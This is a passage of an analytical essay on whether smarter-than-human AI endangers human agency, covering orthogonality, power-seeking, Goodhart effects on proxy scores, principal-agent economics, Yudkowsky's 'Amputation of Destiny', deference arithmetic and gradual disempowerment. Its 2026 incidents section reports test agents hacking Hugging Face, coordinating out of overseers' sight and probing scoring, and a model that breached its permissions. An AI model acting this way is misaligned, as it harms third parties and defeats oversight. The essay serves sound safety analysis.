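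He also raises the problem of whose objectives count. He imagines a hungry woman who comes home to a robot that cares about everyone. It tells her that people in Somalia need its help more urgently, and leaves her to make her own dinner. Similarly, a machine could be very good for cancer patients and do nothing for the researcher.

### Whether intelligence brings good goals

Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis implies that we can't count on a mind clever enough to cure cancer to also see what matters. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, explains the thesis as the claim that intelligence has no intrinsic relationship to final goals, the things a mind wants for their own sake. On this view, a machine may be superb at working out how to get what it wants without wanting human welfare or any other particular thing.

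For example, a chess program that searches for the move most likely to win needs only a small change to search for the move most likely to lose. It would be extremely good at losing because it would search just as deeply.

The main objection is that some goals are irrational in themselves. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Monday. The man may plan cleverly to get what he wants, but his preference itself seems irrational. If there are truths about what is worth wanting, a superior mind might discover them, as it discovers truths in mathematics, and change its goals.

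This would refute the thesis only if discovering such a truth always changed what the discoverer wanted. Bostrom replies that by intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and reasoning about how to achieve goals, which a mind could have without being rational in Parfit's fuller sense. A skilled con artist understands his victims' distress and uses that understanding to rob them. Perhaps a much more intelligent mind could not be so cold, but nobody has shown why.

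A more practical doubt about the orthogonality thesis is that it concerns which minds are possible, not which ones people are likely to build. Developers train language models on an enormous amount of human writing and then train them further to be helpful. Some philosophers think this makes such systems easier to align than earlier kinds of AI, and Tarsney himself says it is unclear how hard alignment will be. The thesis removes one reason for assuming that a superior machine will have good goals, but it doesn't imply that the goals will be bad.

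People who expect trouble usually add that power is useful for almost any goal. In Russell's example, a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead, so a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stay switched on. Tarsney finds some truth in this. But he proves that an agent's options can't always be ranked by how much power they give it unless we know its goals, so we often can't use the argument to predict what a machine will do. The argument is more useful for prediction when the machine has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Dmitri Gallow and David Thorstad doubt that anyone has yet shown that machines would seek power by default.

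### Choosing by an imperfect score

A machine can also do harm when its goal is close to the right one. Suppose the researcher asks her machine to choose the most promising of many compounds. She can't measure how much each would help patients, so the machine uses a proxy, a measurable stand-in for that benefit. It scores each compound by how well it kills tumour cells in a dish.

score = true value + error

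In the simplest version, the true values and the errors are independent, and both follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The machine picks the compound with the highest score, and a more capable machine can examine more compounds.

Each compound's score is the sum of its true value and an error. The two vary equally, so on average half of a high score is error. The best score averages 2.18 among 10 compounds and 4.58 among 1,000, which gives expected true values of 1.09 and 2.29. A more capable machine that searches more compounds therefore still helps patients more, although the best score is on average twice the benefit they will get.

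This reassuring result depends on extreme errors being very rare. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied heavy-tailed errors, meaning that enormous errors are much more common than on a bell curve. They proved that if the errors are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the machine selects for higher and higher scores, the true value of its choices falls back to the average it would get by choosing at random.

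The same thing happens in a cruder example, where the test adds a huge error to the score of one compound in a thousand. These errors vary so much in size that whenever any are present, the machine picks the compound with the largest. If the errors fall at random, that compound will on average be no better than one chosen at random. But they may fall on harmful compounds, such as bleach, which kills every tumour cell in a dish but would also kill the patient. In the last column, every compound with a huge error has a true value of −5.

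| Compounds examined | Normal errors only | Huge errors at random | Huge errors on harmful compounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.60 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.84 | −2.32 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.00 | −5.00 |

A machine that examines 10 compounds has about a 1% chance of finding one with a huge error. At 1,000 compounds the chance is 63%, and at 10,000 the machine is almost certain to find one and choose it. Of the four machines in the table, the one that examines 100 compounds is the most useful in both columns with huge errors.

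A proxy that looks excellent can still fail in this way. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, estimate how selective one can safely be when errors are heavy-tailed. If the score has a correlation of 0.9 with true value, restricting the choice to less than roughly the top half of the options can be counterproductive. Choosing safely from the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

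It is uncertain how often real errors are like this. Kwa and colleagues examined two of the automated scorers that developers use to train language models, and the scores looked light-tailed, as in the reassuring case. But they think that error and true value are probably not independent in practice. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption of independence. When errors were normally distributed and varied less than the true values, a more selective machine still did better, but in an example with heavy-tailed errors, the expected true value fell towards its minimum. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes a 2022 experimental study which found that more capable agents often scored higher on a faulty proxy and did worse at what their designers wanted.

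The model leaves out an important part of intelligence, because its machine gets better only at searching. A cleverer machine might recognize that bleach is a ridiculous answer and suggest testing compounds on healthy cells as well, but only if it is trying to help patients. A machine trying to get a high score has no reason to mention the bleach, however well it understands what the researcher meant. In an essay for Edge, Russell wrote that "being better at making decisions is not the same as making better decisions". He added that nobody yet knows how far greater capability magnifies the harm from small errors in a machine's values.

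### What a cleverer agent costs

People have always had to rely on experts whose motives differ from theirs. Economists, who have studied this problem for decades, call the person who hands over a task the principal and the person who does it the agent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three costs of this arrangement that Michael Jensen and William Meckling identified in 1976. The principal pays to monitor the agent, the agent pays to provide guarantees, and the principal still loses something because the agent's decisions aren't quite the ones she would have made.

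Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, uses this research to argue against fears about AI. His *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* answers Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who worries that machines will get better at pursuing whatever is easy to measure. In one of Christiano's examples, law enforcement drives down complaints and gives people a false sense of security.

Hanson accepts that people may lose more to their agents as the agents become more capable, but he expects the losses to grow roughly in line with the benefits. Suppose an agent produces 100 units of value and the person it works for loses 10 of them, keeping 90. If a more capable agent produces 1,000 and she loses 100, she keeps 900. She would be worse off than before only if she lost more than 910, which is over 91 times the original loss for ten times the benefit. Hanson knows of no research showing that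 losses grow this fast, and he writes that the research "has not found that smarter agents are more problematic, all else equal". Economists' models usually assume that agents reason perfectly, yet the losses in these models are typically modest.

He asks readers to imagine a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs help running a kingdom. He doubts that the child would be better off with stupider ministers.

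Capable guardians have both protected and betrayed England's child kings. Henry III was nine when he became king in 1216, during a civil war and a French invasion. His regent, William Marshal, was one of the ablest soldiers of the age. Marshal defeated the invaders, and Henry reigned for 56 years. Edward V was twelve when he became king in 1483. His uncle and protector, Richard, was also an able soldier and administrator, and took the throne within three months. Edward was never seen again. He might have been safer with a less able uncle, but he most needed a loyal one.

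In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reply to Hanson that economists have hardly studied the relevant case, in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. After a long search and conversations with specialists, they found only two papers on it. Nearly all the models also assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do, although people who worry about AI accidents fear that the machine will do something nobody thought of. The models usually assume that a court will enforce any contract, too. Carlier and Davidson add that small changes in a model's assumptions can greatly change its conclusions.

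Christiano worries that AI systems could gain influence through people's ordinary losses to their AI agents and later use it in ways that people can't reverse. When asked, he said he did not expect these losses to be unusually large.

Hanson thinks those who say that AI is radically different have to argue for it, and he regards complaints about a model's assumptions as an excuse that would work against any theory. He is right that anyone predicting a catastrophe should give reasons. But his opponents can make their case without support from the research, as long as it contains almost nothing about agents much cleverer than their principals. On that point, Carlier and Davidson have the stronger argument.

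Hanson also qualifies his claim with "all else equal," and he lists several things that do make agents harder to manage, including actions the principal can't see, agents who can't easily be replaced, and agents who can easily coordinate with one another. A superior machine might well make some of these worse. The researcher can't follow all of its reasoning, and a thousand copies of one program may cooperate more easily than a thousand employees.

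A common remedy is to pay agents for results, as companies do when they give managers shares. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that this cannot influence an AI agent. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, explores whether market prices could have a similar effect. In his model, a company's AI values the company's profits but also values success at an unauthorised task, such as passing a test without doing the work the test was meant to measure. If AI systems everywhere divert computing power to such tasks, companies have less use for workers, and wages fall. This makes the remaining useful work more profitable, so the AI has a stronger reason to do it.

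The restraint weakens if diversion also raises the risk of a disaster that hurts all companies at once, because a disaster destroys profits but not test scores. The economy could then settle into a good state with little diversion or a bad one with a lot. Pinter asked leading AI models to suggest realistic numbers, and their central estimates implied the good state, at least for now. These estimates are weak evidence because the models were in effect judging systems like themselves, and Pinter treats the exercise as exploratory.

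People often benefit from relying on experts whose interests differ from their own. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) mention financial advisers, whose clients would rather not pay the fees but may still be better off with the advice. They prove that it is rational for a person to let an agent make every kind of decision only if its values match the person's almost perfectly. Letting it make one kind of decision can be sensible even if its values differ somewhat, as long as it knows sufficiently more than the person does. The researcher could therefore have good reason to let a machine rank her compounds, but not to let it run the hospital. She would also have to consider that a more capable machine has options she lacks, such as sophisticated ways of manipulating people.

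### Whether the cleverest end up in charge

In The Decoder's *'Apex species'*, Yann LeCun argues that these fears confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. He is sure that AI will one day be more intelligent than people in every domain, and he looks forward to having a staff of superintelligent machines. He says the urge to dominate has "absolutely nothing to do with intelligence", since it varies from person to person and the cleverest employee doesn't automatically become the boss. He expects people to set the machines' goals, so he thinks they can build clever staff that won't try to take over.

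Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, is much more worried. He points out that there are very few examples of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. The only good example he can think of is a baby controlling its mother by crying, and he says it took a lot of evolution to make that possible.

LeCun's example shows that being cleverer isn't enough to put someone in charge. The orthogonality thesis supports him, although people usually cite it against optimists. If intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, it is compatible with having no desire to dominate. But a company's cleverest engineer is only a little cleverer than her boss, who can follow most of what she does. He can also dismiss her, and shareholders and courts recognise his authority. We can't infer from this example what would happen if she were as far beyond him as he is beyond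 a chimpanzee, or if nobody could dismiss her. Power could also be useful to a machine that has no desire to dominate people.

Hinton's comparison covers much larger gaps in intelligence. Chimpanzees are stronger than people, yet they survive largely where people let them. But engineers have some influence over a machine's goals, which chimpanzees never had over ours. Hinton's examples suggest that a less intelligent mind can't rely on controlling a much more intelligent one unless the more intelligent one cares about it, but they don't prove that people can't build a machine that cares. His example of a baby and its mother gives some reason to hope that they can, and he has since suggested giving AI something like a mother's instincts.

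LeCun and Hinton therefore disagree more about whether developers will manage to give machines the right goals than about intelligence. LeCun assumes that developers will succeed, but his office example can't show this.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) found a similar pattern in the wider debate, using language models to extract the reasoning behind guests' opinions on the Lex Fridman Podcast. Of 209 conclusions about whether AI threatens human existence, 87 were optimistic and 106 pessimistic. The two sides disagreed mainly about forecasts and about what would cause what, and seldom about values. For example, LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but they disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Yampolskiy thinks permanent control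 of a superintelligence is impossible, like a perpetual motion machine.

### The incidents of 2026

Events in 2026 provided some evidence about how well developers control their systems. In an attack from 11 to 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to its technical report, OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them.

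METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation in August. It reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents' main motive was to understand how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

If METR is right, the agents were pursuing something close to a proxy, and they harmed another company without anyone giving them a hostile goal. They also coordinated and acted where their principal couldn't see them, which are two of the behaviours on Hanson's list. But this was a test of hacking ability, so it is weaker evidence of how the same systems would behave in a cancer laboratory. It also doesn't show that more capable models generally behave worse.

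In late September, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its permissions. This counts against LeCun's confidence that developers can simply choose a machine's goals, since OpenAI presumably wanted a model that respected its limits. But the company found the problem and held back a valuable product, which is evidence against the idea that nobody will notice such a failure in time.

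In October 2025, Anthropic published an assessment of whether misaligned actions by its model Claude Opus 4 might contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible. METR reviewed the work and agreed with that overall judgement. This outside review is valuable because Anthropic has an interest in finding that its own model poses little risk.

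The finding is compatible with what happened in July 2026. A system that is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe can still break into somebody's computers, and the attack on Hugging Face, though serious, was not a catastrophe. But Anthropic assessed an older model, Claude Opus 4, and was confident partly because that model probably couldn't carry out complicated sabotage without anyone noticing. Developers would need a different reason for confidence in a much more capable model.

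## Agency beside a benevolent superior mind

Suppose developers do find a good reason for confidence, and the machine in the hospital has the same goals as the researcher and her patients. It won't seize power or chase a faulty score. But if it knew better than she did about nearly everything, it could still leave her with little say over her own life, reducing both parts of her agency, her choices and their effects, without ever overruling her.

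### The lion and the Minds

In C. S. Lewis's *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*, four English children help the talking lion Aslan free Narnia from a witch who has imposed endless winter. In his essay *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that they help much, because Aslan has already raised an army when they arrive and defeats the witch himself. Yudkowsky thinks the story would make more sense without the lion, because the children could then lead the army themselves.

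He finds the same flaw in the Culture, the society in Iain M. Banks's *Look to Windward* and other novels. Its people need no money and live in perfect health for about four hundred years, and superintelligent machines called Minds run their ships and cities. Banks writes that the Culture can satisfy every desire from within itself except "the urge not to feel useless". To feel useful, its people go out to improve less advanced civilisations, though a Mind could do that better too.

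Yudkowsky objects to the Minds acting in the same world as people, because they then replace people as the main characters. He doesn't object to cleverer beings as such, since he believes the universe is so large that it already contains minds far beyond ours, and those do him no harm. Nor is he complaining that the Minds meddle, although in the novels they do use people as pawns. He asks whether people would prefer to live without any Minds if they could keep their health, wealth and freedom. If they would, the Minds are at best a drawback worth accepting for those benefits.

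He also dislikes how the Minds help. When someone in the Culture wants something, a Mind provides it instead of telling her to work it out herself. People have little reason to become more capable, and they seem no cleverer at four hundred than in their youth.

Yudkowsky suggests three remedies:

- keep superintelligences off the field where people live their lives
- let people grow more intelligent at a pace that is good for them, perhaps until they become Minds
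- give future people a different emotional make-up, so that abler minds don't make them feel overshadowed

As part of the first remedy, he wants the first superintelligence to have no conscious experience, so that it wouldn't be a person who could replace humanity in the main role. That doesn't seem to be enough. A lion with no inner life would still have beaten the witch, and the children would still have made little difference. The machine would also have to hold back and decide which struggles to leave to people, and few parents would want it to leave them their child's leukaemia as a worthwhile challenge.

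A reader of the essay objected to the second remedy that, among six billion people, somebody will want to become a Mind at once and will overshadow the others just as a machine would. Yudkowsky replied that a superintelligence could separate people who grow too fast from the rest, or slow their experience of time so that nobody pulls far ahead. But a superintelligence that sets the pace of everyone's life is still intervening in human affairs. The third remedy does nothing for people already alive unless they are willing to change themselves. One reader thought they should be. He told anyone who had to feel needed to go and live in a world that needed them, and asked to be sent to the Culture.

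Other readers rejected the complaint. One said he would never be the main character anyway, so he didn't care who was, as long as the story continued. This resembles Amodei's remark that most people are not the best at anything. But someone who will never be a hero of history can still be the main character in her own marriage or on her hospital ward, and the Minds could take over there too.

Another reader argued that people in the Culture do need the Minds, to protect them from one another. Human societies always contain a few people who would wreck a good arrangement for glory or gain, and the Minds can stop them. Anyone who would otherwise live under a warlord gains a lot of agency from this. It is a good argument for having the Minds keep the peace, but it doesn't show that they should also run the hospitals and write the music.

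### Whether people should want God to exist

Yudkowsky mostly appeals to what his readers would prefer, and one of them complained that he gave few arguments. Philosophers of religion have argued in more detail about a similar question, whether it would be good if God existed. Thomas Nagel wrote that he hopes there is no God, and Kahane (2011), in *Should We Want God to Exist?*, explained how such a hope could be reasonable. Kahane means a God who is all-knowing, all-powerful and perfectly good, so his argument doesn't depend on bad intentions.

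In *Is Anti-Theism Incoherent?*, Kahane lists the drawbacks of God's existence. Nobody could have full privacy, because God would know everyone's innermost thoughts. People could never be fully independent, or God's moral equals, because they would be subordinates with a part to play in his plan. They could also never completely understand the universe. God would do nothing wrong here. He can't help knowing everything, so his existence alone would take away people's privacy.

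A kind machine could avoid most of the drawbacks that come with God's nature, and people could reasonably blame it if it didn't. It would have to watch people to learn their secrets, and it could choose not to. It didn't create them and has no plan that they were born to serve, though they might come to depend on it for food and medicine. Greater intelligence wouldn't in itself give it a higher moral standing, since nobody thinks a genius's pain matters more than anyone else's. It could also explain much of what it knew. But the machine may still be a greater worry than God when it comes to privacy. In Stephen T. Davis's dialogue *On Preferring that God Not Exist (or that God Exist)* (2014), William compares God's knowledge of him to voyeurs peeking in at windows, which Jill finds absurd. The comparison is less absurd for a machine if a company owns it and keeps the records.

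Critics have replied that a perfectly good God would make up for any harm. In *On Preferring God's Non-Existence*, Kraay and Dragos (2013) start from a principle many philosophers accept, that God allows an evil only to secure a greater good or prevent a worse one. If losing one's privacy is an evil, God must have a good enough reason to allow it, so his existence can't make the world worse overall.

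Kahane answers that the principle and the complaint compare different things. Invented values for four possible worlds show how.

| | People exist | No people exist |
|---|---|---|
| God exists | 80 | 50 |
| God doesn't exist | 90 | 0 |

God can choose only between the worlds in the top row. He creates people because 80 is more than 50, and so he allows no pointless evil. But the complaint compares the two worlds that contain people, and the one without God is better, by 90 to 80. Kahane doesn't claim these are the real values. He has even suggested that a world with God would probably be better on the whole. He thinks we can't settle the matter without arguing about how much privacy and independence are worth.

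People might be better off if a superior machine had never existed, even if it is kind, because its kindness only means that it does its best given that it exists. Unlike God, it could put this right by switching itself off. But by then people might depend on it so much that switching it off would do more harm than leaving it on.

Kahane's strongest case concerns particular people, who may have built their lives around independence so completely that God's existence would rob those lives of meaning. Penner (2015), in *Personal Anti-Theism and the Meaningful Life Argument*, turns this into a formal argument that such a person could rationally prefer that God not exist, though he rejects it. He also considers a case from Klaas Kraay, in which God's existence makes a mother's life meaningless but guarantees her children eternal happiness. It seems selfish of her to prefer that God not exist.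 Penner suggests that if contributing to her children's happiness gives her life meaning, her life isn't meaningless.

That reply won't help a mother whose children owe their happiness to a machine, because she may have contributed nothing. Her interest in a meaningful life does conflict with their interest in being happy. She can reasonably regret what she has lost, as Lederman grieves the loss of needed work, and still think the machine should stay.

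### When to defer

A kind machine can reduce someone's influence just by giving good advice. Suppose a researcher must answer a hundred yes/no questions, such as whether to continue with a certain drug. She gets 70% of such questions right, and an adviser gets 90% right. Their errors are independent, so the adviser is no more likely to be wrong when she is. On average, both will be right on 63 questions, only the adviser on 27, only the researcher on 7, and neither on 3.

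| | Adviser right | Adviser wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher right | 63 | 7 |
| Researcher wrong | 27 | 3 |

They disagree on 27 + 7 = 34 questions, and the adviser is right about 27 of them:

27 ÷ 34 = 0.79

So when they disagree, she should always go with the adviser. This raises her accuracy from 70% to 90%, but her own judgement never changes an answer. If their errors are independent, she should defer to anyone more reliable than she is, so an adviser who is right 71% of the time would take away her influence as completely as one who is right 99% of the time.

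She regains some influence if she can do something other than answer yes or no. When she and the adviser agree, they are both wrong in 3 cases out of 66, or about 5%. When they disagree, the adviser is wrong in 7 out of 34, or about 21%. Suppose a wrong answer is ten times as bad as having to order a further test, which settles the question. The test is then worth ordering if the chance of error is above 10%, so she should order it when they disagree but not when they agree. Her opinion now affects what happens in 34 cases out of a hundred, although she is still the less reliable of the two.

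She may also be unusually good at some of the questions. Suppose she is right 95% of the time on 20 of the hundred and about 64% of the time on the others, for an average of 70%. If she follows her own judgement on those 20, she changes about three answers and overall accuracy rises from 90% to 91%. But she has to know which questions they are. If she picks 20 on which she is right only 70% of the time, overall accuracy falls to 86%, a loss four times as large as the gain from picking correctly.

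Many decisions depend on what a person wants as well as on facts. A patient choosing between two treatments needs to know what each will do and how much she would mind the side effects. Suppose the adviser is right about the effects 90% of the time and the patient 70%, but she is right about her own wishes 95% of the time and the adviser 75%. If a good decision requires being right about both, and the errors are again independent, the chances of a good decision are as follows.

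| Who judges the effects | Who judges her wishes | Chance of a good decision |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Patient | 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.67 |
| Adviser | Adviser | 0.90 × 0.75 = 0.68 |
| Adviser | Patient | 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.86 |

The adviser alone does hardly better than the patient alone, despite its medical knowledge. They do much better together, when each judges what they know best. This protects the patient's influence only while she knows her wishes better than the adviser does, and a machine that had watched her for years might guess them very well. But people don't always have a wish that someone else could discover. A woman wondering whether to have a child may not know what she wants until she decides, and others may not know before then either.

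Finally, she may value making the choice herself. If a right decision is worth 10 to her and a wrong one nothing, deferring is worth 9 on average and deciding alone is worth 7. She should decide alone if she values the choice itself at more than 2. If a right decision is worth 1,000, she would have to value the choice at more than 200. This may be why people like to choose their own dinner but leave the details of an operation to the surgeon. With marriage, the stakes are high but people want to choose even more, because part of what they want is a husband or wife they chose themselves.

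### What people do with advice

In experiments, people often fail to make good use of a better adviser. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, a person and an AI working together did worse than the better of the two did alone. The combination tended to outperform both when the person was better than the AI, but adding a person to a better AI tended to worsen the results, as the calculation predicts for someone who overrides a more reliable adviser. The losses came mainly in decisions, and people gained more from AI when creating something.

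People also seem to want some part in the result. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to forecast students' test scores with the help of an imperfect algorithm. Participants were much more willing to rely on it if they could adjust its forecasts, even if only slightly. They may have valued having a say, or simply thought they could improve the forecasts.

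Relying on a machine may also make people less able to do without it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found such growths in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so the patients or the workload may have changed too. If reliance caused the drop, a person who defers because she is right only 70% of the time may later be right only 60% of the time, and have even more reason to defer.

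### The puppeted life

If a machine is the better judge of everything and she always follows its advice, she ends up with a life that Amodei lists among the dangers of powerful AI. He imagines people "puppeted" by AI systems that watch their every move and tell them exactly what to do and say. He writes that such a life might be good in a sense, but would lack freedom and any pride of accomplishment. He thinks ordinary business incentives and transactions that people nominally agree to could lead there without anyone being forced. The deference calculation suggests how this could happen, because each piece of advice improves the result and she never has a good reason to refuse any single one.

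Such a machine may not really be kind, since it gets her the right answers but ignores whether they are her own. If it understood that she wanted to run her own life, it would presumably give less advice, or wait until she asked. Amodei proposes a similar remedy, which is for AI models to have their users' long-term interests at heart, in a way that thoughtful people would endorse.

A benevolent superior mind might still have to decide how to respond to an anxious man who finds choices painful and asks it to make them all. Refusing would overrule him for the sake of his freedom, but if it agreed, he would be choosing to let it control his life. It might agree for a month and then ask him again, though that would also be a decision about how he should live.

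A deeper objection is that people would then be free only because the machine thought freedom was good for them. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave whose kind master never interferes with him is still not free, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. If Pettit is right, the machine's kindness is not enough to make the researcher free. She also needs the power to overrule or dismiss the machine, even if she never uses it.

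### Losing influence by degrees

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humanity as a whole could lose that power without any machine seizing it. They think economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but more because these institutions depend on human work and thought. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. A government funded by taxing its citizens has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. That reason would be much weaker if the government were funded by taxing AI profits instead. Even the cruellest governments of the past needed people, which limited how badly they could treat them for long.

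Competition would push people out of decision-making and work. A company that lets AI make its decisions will beat a slower one that insists on human checks. Young people will stop training for work that machines seem about to take over, leaving fewer people able to do it. Companies that grow rich this way can spend money to shape laws and public opinion, so people can't easily use politics to protect their place in the economy. Amodei shares part of this worry because he thinks democracy ultimately depends on the economy needing the population.

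People might lose economic influence for a long time without noticing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they control 90 of every 100 units of spending. The economy then grows tenfold, and they control 200 of the 1,000 units. They are more than twice as rich, but their share has fallen from 90% to 20%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It is more serious for things whose supply can't grow tenfold, such as land. If land went to bidders in proportion to their spending, people's share of it would also fall from 90% to 20%. In the worst case, absolute disempowerment, people in an immensely rich economy would struggle to afford food and a home.

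One reason for doubt is that pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. The evidence from oil is mixed. Several governments that live on oil revenue give their citizens very little say, but Norway has remained a democracy. It was already one when it found oil, which suggests that people have the best chance of keeping their influence if they secure it while they are still needed.

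*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios in which people gradually lose power as AI advances, observing that they all assume uninterrupted AI progress. People who are losing their livelihoods may well interrupt it, through strikes or elections. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that each defence weakens as the others fail, but they haven't shown that all of them must fail.

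Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) add in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people can delegate to a machine without being disempowered. They may still have the right to decide, alternatives to the machine, and institutions that can change the arrangement. They are permanently disempowered only if they lose every realistic way to regain control. By this test, a hospital that lets a machine run its pharmacy has lost little if it could take the pharmacy back next year, but much more if its pharmacists have retired and nobody has trained new ones, even if the contract still gives it the right to decide.

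It also matters whom the machines are kind to. Kulveit and colleagues say that making each AI system do what its designers intend wouldn't prevent the problem. This seems right, because a loyal machine will help its company replace workers and lobby ministers. A machine that cared about people in general might warn them, or refuse. Amodei hopes that people can use trustworthy AI to anticipate and prevent such problems. But a company whose machine refused might lose business to one whose machine didn't, so a few kind machines might not be enough.

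### How abler minds can enlarge agency

Relying on a superior mind may not always reduce people's agency. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that people with a broken tap call a plumber without worrying about their self-reliance. He thought people want responsibility for their ultimate goals and can leave much of the rest to others. On this view, a person can gain agency by giving up control over how to reach those goals.

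Suppose the researcher wants to find a treatment for one rare tumour before she retires. She has a 5% chance alone and a 60% chance with the machine. The machine will choose the hypotheses and do most of the work, so she would have less influence over how the research is done. But her decision to study this tumour rather than another would be twelve times as likely to lead to a treatment for it, which gives her far more influence over the outcome. The patient choosing a treatment gains in a similar way, because the adviser's knowledge of the effects makes her much more likely to get what she wants.

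A more capable mind can also give people new choices. A cure, for example, lets a bedridden man decide how to spend his day. Lederman imagines five-day journeys to Mars, where the highest mountain is more than twice as tall as Everest. These gains may be largest for people who have few choices now and have never had a leading role in anything.

A machine could teach people abilities that they keep when it is off, but that depends on how it teaches. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school pupils practised mathematics with different kinds of help. Pupils who used an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than those without AI, but 17% worse in a later exam that they took without help. Another group used a chatbot that gave teacher-designed hints and held back the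 answers. They did 127% better in practice than the pupils without AI and about as well in the exam. The hints largely prevented the harm but didn't produce the lasting gain that a superb teacher might. The experiment supports Yudkowsky's view that a helpful mind should sometimes tell people to work things out for themselves.

### Becoming oneself

Lederman thinks there is at least one job that no machine can take away, which is making oneself into a particular person. He calls this self-fashioning, and it covers a person's own kind of patience, modesty, humour and rage as well as clothes and tattoos. He regards a character as something like a work of art, made partly by choice and partly by chance. He says only that self-fashioning could give "some of us" something more to live for.

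A machine could help with self-fashioning. It could suggest better jokes to a short-tempered father, or tell him when to leave the room. If it did this all day, people might find him funny and patient, but he would be following a script. Lederman is right that nobody else can do a person's self-fashioning, because it wouldn't then be her own, but she can still stop doing it. Lederman has a similar worry about writing. Handwriting was once part of who a person was, and he asks whether people will also lose their style and voice when machines help with everything they write.

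Jason Polak, commenting on the essay, objected that becoming oneself requires real objectives and challenges. He seems partly right, since people usually become patient by waiting for things that matter to them, or by looking after someone who is slow to get better, rather than by deciding to be patient. But a difficult rock climb of the kind Lederman enjoys, or a difficult friend, can also teach patience. Self-fashioning may therefore survive without work that needs doing, but probably not in a puppeted life, in which the machine handles every difficulty.

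Lederman also thinks that people will still have to weigh arguments and make up their own minds, even if machines come to find all the new arguments. The deference calculation seems to imply instead that a person who wants the right answer should take it from the better judge, which may be true when she only needs the answer. But if a machine correctly tells a woman that she would be right to forgive her father, she can believe it without having forgiven him.
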